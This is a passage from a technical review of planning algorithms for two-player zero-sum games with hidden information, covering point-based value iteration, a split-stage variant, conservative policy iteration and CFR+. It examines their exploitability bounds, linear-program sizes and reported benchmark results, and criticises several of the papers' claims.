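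According to both 2026 papers by Escudie and colleagues, this program needs one constraint for each deterministic rule the opponent could use, which would be 2^64 constraints at stage 3. But the program Delage and colleagues describe has a constraint only for each stored reply. It starts small and grows with the search, though a tight bound may eventually need a great many replies.

### Point-based value iteration

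In 2003, Joelle Pineau and colleagues introduced point-based value iteration (PBVI), a planning method for a single player. It improves value estimates at a finite sample of beliefs and relies on nearby beliefs having similar values. Escudie and colleagues adapted it to zero-sum games in 2025.

Their planner stores a collection of strategies for the rest of the game for player 1, each with a set Γ of value vectors. Each vector α gives player 1's expected total against one reply by player 2, for every combination of hidden state and private history of player 1. The estimated value of an occupancy state is

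V(σ) = max_Γ Σ_{θ^2} Pr(θ^2 | σ) min_{α ∈ Γ} α · c(θ^2),

where c(θ^2) is player 2's belief about the hidden state and player 1's history. Player 2 chooses the best reply at each of their own histories, and player 1 chooses the stored strategy that does best overall.

At stage 1 of matching pennies, player 1 has nothing left to decide, so there is only one set of vectors, containing (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Their minimum is the tent from the backward calculation. If player 1 also had to guess whether a coin hidden by player 2 showed heads or tails, there would be one set for each guess.

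The planner alternates between two steps:

1. It simulates play one stage forwards from the sampled states and adds new beliefs that lie far from those already in the sample. The sample can double in size each time.
2. It works backwards from the last stage. At each sampled state it solves a linear program for player 1's best rule, and stores this rule together with the later strategy it leads into.

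To make the final strategy safe, the planner extracts it from occupancy sets.

### The exploitability bound and what pruning costs

The planner calculates player 2's replies only for sampled beliefs. Between two sampled beliefs, player 2 may have a better reply that isn't in store, and player 1's strategy then looks safer than it is. Escudie and colleagues bound the resulting exploitability. For a game with H stages, their bound is

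4mδ/(1 − γ)² · [1 − (H + 1)γ^H + Hγ^{H+1}].

Here m is the largest absolute reward at any stage. Every belief that player 2 could hold is within a distance δ of a sampled one, where distance is the sum of absolute differences. The formula is 4mδ multiplied by (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + Hγ^{H−1}).

With m = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 46δ for five stages and 121δ for ten. To guarantee an exploitability of 0.1, δ must be below 0.0022 for five stages and below 0.0008 for ten. The beliefs also get longer, since they cover all of player 1's histories. The bound proves that the method converges as the sample becomes denser, but it is impractical for guaranteeing low exploitability in a long game.

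The planner can also save time and memory by pruning vectors that others appear to dominate, or sampled states that seem redundant. Either kind of pruning can introduce an error, because something that makes no difference at the sampled points may matter between them. Escudie and colleagues can control each error separately, but they warn that the errors may compound if both kinds are used, and then the formal guarantee no longer holds. The most reliable version in their tests uses pruning.

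### Splitting each stage in two

The linear program in the 2025 method deals with all the stored strategies at once, so it becomes large as the planner stores more. In February 2026, Escudie and colleagues split the calculation. The planner first chooses player 1's rule, which leads to an intermediate occupancy state that includes player 1's action:

x(s, θ, a^1) = σ(s, θ) β^1(a^1 | θ^1).

It then chooses player 2's rule and accounts for the reward, the discount and the random draws.

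This lets the planner calculate player 2's replies at the intermediate state once, store them, and test many rules for player 1 against them. It changes neither the game, since player 2 still acts without knowing player 1's choice, nor the value, since the Bellman equation already takes a maximum over player 1's rules and then a minimum over player 2's.

For player 1, the planner solves a separate small program for each stored set Γ and keeps the best result. The program maximises the sum of w(θ^2) over player 2's histories, subject to

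w(θ^2) ≤ Σ_{s, θ^1, a^1} σ(s, θ^1, θ^2) β^1(a^1 | θ^1) α(s, θ^1, a^1)

for every α in Γ. For player 2, it solves one larger program that mixes the stored strategies of player 1.

To compare the sizes, take a stage with 64 private histories, two actions and two observations per player, and suppose the planner has stored 100 strategies with 20 vectors each. Leaving out the conditions that probabilities add up to 1, the formulas in the two 2026 papers give roughly these sizes:

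| Method | Programs per update | Variables in each | Inequalities in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBVI with a single program | 1 | 25,600 | 512,000 |
| Split, player 1's step | 100 | 192 | 1,280 |
| Split, player 2's step | 1 | 12,800 | 512,000 |
| Conservative policy iteration | 1 for each player | 448 | 5,120 |

The program for player 2 has half as many variables as the old one but the same number of inequalities, so its size alone doesn't explain the large speed-ups in the experiments. The split method also has to sample states at twice as many points, which makes the speed-ups even harder to explain by size.

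The update that the paper calls polynomial is polynomial in the number of histories and stored vectors, both of which still grow with the horizon. One stage later, there are four times as many histories, and every program in the table is about four times as large even if the planner stores nothing new.

The printed programs in the 2025 paper and the February paper also seem to contain a mistake. They let player 2 choose a different action against each stored strategy, as if player 2 knew which one player 1 had drawn. Suppose player 2 picks first in matching pennies, and the planner has stored "heads" and "tails" for player 1. Player 1 can guarantee 0.2 by mixing them, but the printed programs give −1. The mistake is probably in the text rather than the software, because both methods find the known value of Kuhn poker. The linear program for conservative policy iteration has separate variables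 for each of player 2's actions and avoids the problem.

### Conservative policy iteration

PBVI stores many strategies because it estimates values across a wide range of occupancy states. The conservative policy iteration that Escudie and colleagues published in October 2026 stores one current strategy per player, along with the value vectors for the opponent's replies to it. Each iteration has four steps:

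1. Follow the current strategies forwards to get one occupancy state per stage.
2. Work backwards from the last stage. For each player, find the rule that guarantees the most from that occupancy state onwards, assuming the player keeps their current rules for later stages.
3. Move the current rule part of the way towards the new one.
4. Mix in a small probability of random actions, so that no history disappears from the calculation.

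The partial move in step 3 makes the method "conservative". This move averages probabilities separately at each history, which is how the "A then B" player lost half the expected score. Small moves limit this loss, because the loss from combining changes at two stages shrinks with the square of the step size.

This method needs much smaller programs than PBVI because it doesn't have to consider a collection of alternative strategies. The number of private histories still grows with the horizon, as does the number of possible replies by the opponent.

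Escudie and colleagues prove that the method converges to an equilibrium under certain conditions, including gradually shrinking steps. Their proof requires the opponent's best response to stay the same when the strategies change slightly. This condition often fails at an equilibrium where players randomise. In matching pennies, for example, player 2's best response changes from heads to tails at p = 0.4.

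The method can go wrong in the two-stage version of that game. At stage 0, player 1's program already accounts for player 2's best reply, so it returns p = 0.4 straight away. At stage 1, player 2's program takes p as given. If the random actions in step 4 are equally likely, they push p slightly above 0.4, and the program returns "always tails". Player 2's strategy therefore moves towards "always tails" in every iteration. Nothing corrects this, because player 1's program depends on player 2's best reply and not on player 2's current strategy. Player 2 could end up conceding 1 instead of 0.2.

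In an appendix, Escudie and colleagues acknowledge that turn-taking games need a different program that allows for earlier deviations by the opponent. They tried such a program on Kuhn poker and describe it as a proof of concept. They consider the change unnecessary when players move simultaneously. But two-stage matching pennies is formally a simultaneous game in which some actions have no effect, so simultaneous moves alone don't make the original method safe.

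### The test problems

Most of the test problems were originally problems for teams. Adversarial tiger and competitive tiger are competitive versions of the tiger problem. In recycling robots, two robots with limited batteries empty rubbish bins, and each sees only part of what is happening. The multi-agent broadcast channel (MABC) is the network-channel problem from the tests of multi-agent A\*. The test problems also include matching pennies and small pursuit-evasion games.

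Escudie and colleagues turn a team problem into a zero-sum game by keeping player 1's reward and giving player 2 its negative. In recycling robots, player 2 therefore tries to minimise the original team score. An appendix to the February paper instead describes a contest in which each robot tries to clean more efficiently than the other. The published values fit the first description better, because a symmetric contest would be worth 0, and recycling robots is worth about 0.32 to player 1 over three stages.

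The matching pennies test differs slightly between papers. With a stated horizon of 5, the game's value is 0.8 in the 2025 results and 1 in the October 2026 results. In the October version, each stage adds 0.2, as if the players repeated the lopsided game.

### Experiments from 2022 to February 2026

In the 2022 experiments by Delage and colleagues, the sequence-form program beat HSVI on almost every instance it finished. Both methods reached their limits by five stages on competitive tiger.

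In 2025, Escudie and colleagues gave each method two hours. On adversarial tiger, HSVI ran out of time with four or more stages, and CFR+ ran out of memory at seven stages. PBVI solved the seven-stage game with an exploitability of 0.00 to two decimal places. On competitive tiger, CFR+ ran out of memory at four stages, while one version of PBVI again reached 0.00.

The paper overstates its results when it says that at least one version of PBVI significantly outperforms both rivals on every benchmark. On four-stage MABC, CFR+ also reached an exploitability of 0.00. On ten-stage matching pennies, CFR+ had an exploitability of 0.06, but PBVI's took too long to measure. PBVI also did badly on one of the four-stage pursuit-evasion games, where its three versions had exploitabilities of 95, 9 and 6.

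The split method was often much faster than the single program on long games. The following results are from the February 2026 paper:

| Problem | Stages | PBVI with a single program | PBVI with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger | 7 | 485 s, exploitability 0.02 | 264 s, exploitability 0.00 |
| Adversarial tiger | 10 | 7,648 s, 0.05 | 287 s, 0.02 |
| MABC | 7 | 3,298 s, 0.04 | 178 s, 0.00 |
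| Recycling robots | 3 | 5 s, 0.00 | 27 s, 0.00 |
| Recycling robots | 10 | 23,798 s, 0.05 | 1,616 s, 0.00 |
| Competitive tiger | 7 | 1,685 s, 0.06 | 450 s, 0.08 |

The split can be slower on short games, such as recycling robots with three stages. Escudie and colleagues write that it matched or lowered the exploitability on all benchmarks at the longest horizons. On competitive tiger, however, the split had the higher exploitability at four, five and seven stages. On adversarial tiger, it reached 14 stages in 1,840 seconds, but with an exploitability of 0.18.

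### Games with 100 stages

In October 2026, Escudie and colleagues reported results for much longer games. On MABC with 100 stages, which has a value of about 1.06, conservative policy iteration reached an exploitability of 0.03 (about 3% of the value) in 1,920 seconds, while CFR+ reached 0.2 (about 19%) in 10,042 seconds. On recycling robots with 100 stages, which has a value of about 4.9, policy iteration reached 0.68 (about 14%) in 4,180 seconds, while CFR+ reached 2 in 13,087 seconds.

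The same authors had reported in February that CFR+ ran out of memory on MABC at only seven stages. They called that implementation "naive", and the October one merges equivalent histories. The October paper also includes tests without pruning, which for CFR+ presumably means without merging, since it stores no value vectors to prune. On five-stage MABC, the longest horizon in those tests, CFR+ took 1,614 seconds instead of 82, and policy iteration took 2,176 instead of 29. The jump to 100 stages therefore comes at least as much from merging as from the new algorithm.

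Merging did not improve CFR+ in every case. On four-stage MABC, the naive version in the February paper reached 0.00 in 4 seconds, while the October version took 49 seconds and reached 0.01, though both papers report using an AMD Ryzen 7 PRO processor. Results for CFR+ appear to depend heavily on the implementation and on when the program stops, so a single comparison with it is weak evidence about the method in general.

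### How the papers measured exploitability

The times for CFR+ in the October comparison include the time spent measuring its exploitability. CFR+ needs a separate calculation for this, while policy iteration estimates exploitability from the value vectors it already has. Escudie and colleagues include the extra time for fairness, but they also publish times without it. On ten-stage adversarial tiger, the time for CFR+ falls from 3,901 to 556 seconds, less than the 824 seconds for policy iteration, although CFR+ had the higher exploitability (0.30 against 0.24). On MABC with 30 stages, policy iteration took 360 seconds and CFR+ took 433, a much smaller gap than the fivefold difference at 100 stages. The paper gives no separate time for measuring CFR+ at 100 stages.

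Escudie and colleagues describe their exploitability figures as approximate. If the stored vectors leave out the opponent's best reply, the estimate for policy iteration is too low. The estimates for CFR+ become noisier as the horizon grows. Computing independent best responses to both methods' final strategies would be a more convincing test, at least for horizons where this is feasible.

The papers also define exploitability differently. The 2025 paper measures how far player 1's strategy falls short of the value of the game, while the October paper reports the error of an approximate equilibrium between the two players. Neither rescales the result as Delage and colleagues did, so the figures tend to grow with the number of stages.

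### Comparisons that are still missing

The October paper compares policy iteration with the 2025 version of PBVI but not with the faster split version from February. The published results for ten stages suggest that this would have changed the picture:

| Problem with ten stages | PBVI with the split | Conservative policy iteration | CFR+ with merged histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger | 287 s, exploitability 0.02 | 824 s, exploitability 0.24 | 3,901 s, exploitability 0.30 |
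| Recycling robots | 1,616 s, 0.00 | 505 s, 0.07 | 1,249 s, 0.15 |
| MABC | 1,377 s, 0.05 | 100 s, 0.01 | 380 s, 0.02 |

The figures come from separate experiments with different stopping rules and exploitability measures, so small differences mean little. But the split method did far better on adversarial tiger, and policy iteration did better on MABC. On recycling robots, policy iteration was faster and the split method was more accurate.

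None of the three later papers reports results for the sequence-form program either. They all use HSVI as a baseline, even though the sequence form had usually beaten it in 2022. A comparison should be possible for shorter games. Recycling robots has three actions and two observations per player, so its five-stage program has at most 15.5 million reward coefficients. If the program finished, it would also give the game's exact value, which could be used to check the other methods' exploitability estimates.
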